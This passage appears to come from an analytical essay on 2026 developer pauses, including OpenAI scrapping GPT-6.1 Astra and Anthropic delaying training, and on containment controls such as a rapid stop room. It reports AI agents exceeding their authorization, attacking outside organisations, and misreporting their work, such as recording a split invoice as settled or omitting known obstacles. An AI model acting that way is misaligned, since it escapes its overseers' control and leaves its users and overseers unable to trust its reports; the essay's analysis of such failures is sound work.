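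| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September | Internal tests of the model | Staying within its authority and reporting its work |
| Anthropic delays initial training of its next model, from November to January | No specific incident, by its own account | Security and alignment |

The first three steps were reactions. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the September halt lasted 11 days, and that OpenAI has since built a control room that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Using that control still depends on someone seeing a reason to give the order.

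No customer had complained in these cases, because the models were in tests or training. The pressure came from outside organisations that the models had attacked, from the press and from governments. That fits the argument by precedent better than the rival reading, which relies on pressure from customers.

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that developers will give up sales over flaws customers haven't seen, because OpenAI scrapped it before any customer had used it. OpenAI said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers might have noticed an agent that exceeded its authority, but an agent that misreports its own work is much closer to the one that recorded a split invoice as settled. OpenAI lost nearly two months of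 sales of an improved model, though customers could presumably keep using GPT-6 Astra.

Two facts weaken this evidence. After a summer of agents publicly exceeding their authority, OpenAI had strong reason to fear another case, and its own researchers had voiced concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The flaws also showed up in OpenAI's tests, so they were not hidden from the developer. The episode suggests that a developer will act on flaws its tests reveal when the subject is already in the news, but it does not show how hard a developer will search for flaws its tests miss.

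It is also unclear whether the delay fixed the reporting problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The comparison is with the older released model, so GPT-6.1 may have been even worse.

Anthropic's delay is the only step in the table that did not follow a specific incident or a failed test. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January. Anthropic first mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing, and the reason it gave then was to protect its models' weights from theft. A company would pay for that protection anyway, because the weights are its most valuable property. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that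 pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. By 30 November the stated aims included better alignment.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside saw the original schedule, that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough, and that its products kept appearing on time. The first objection may weaken, since Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and these evaluators could check such dates. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise does not show that investors reward caution, but they evidently did not punish it.

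The pauses mostly produced containment, meaning isolation, monitoring and the means to stop a model quickly. OpenAI says it relies on these during training because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Containment can limit the damage from a flaw that nobody has found, which is an advantage over retraining. But OpenAI also says that alignment matters more as a model gains wider access. An office agent has to read a firm's mail and pay its bills to be worth buying, so most of that containment no longer applies once it is sold.
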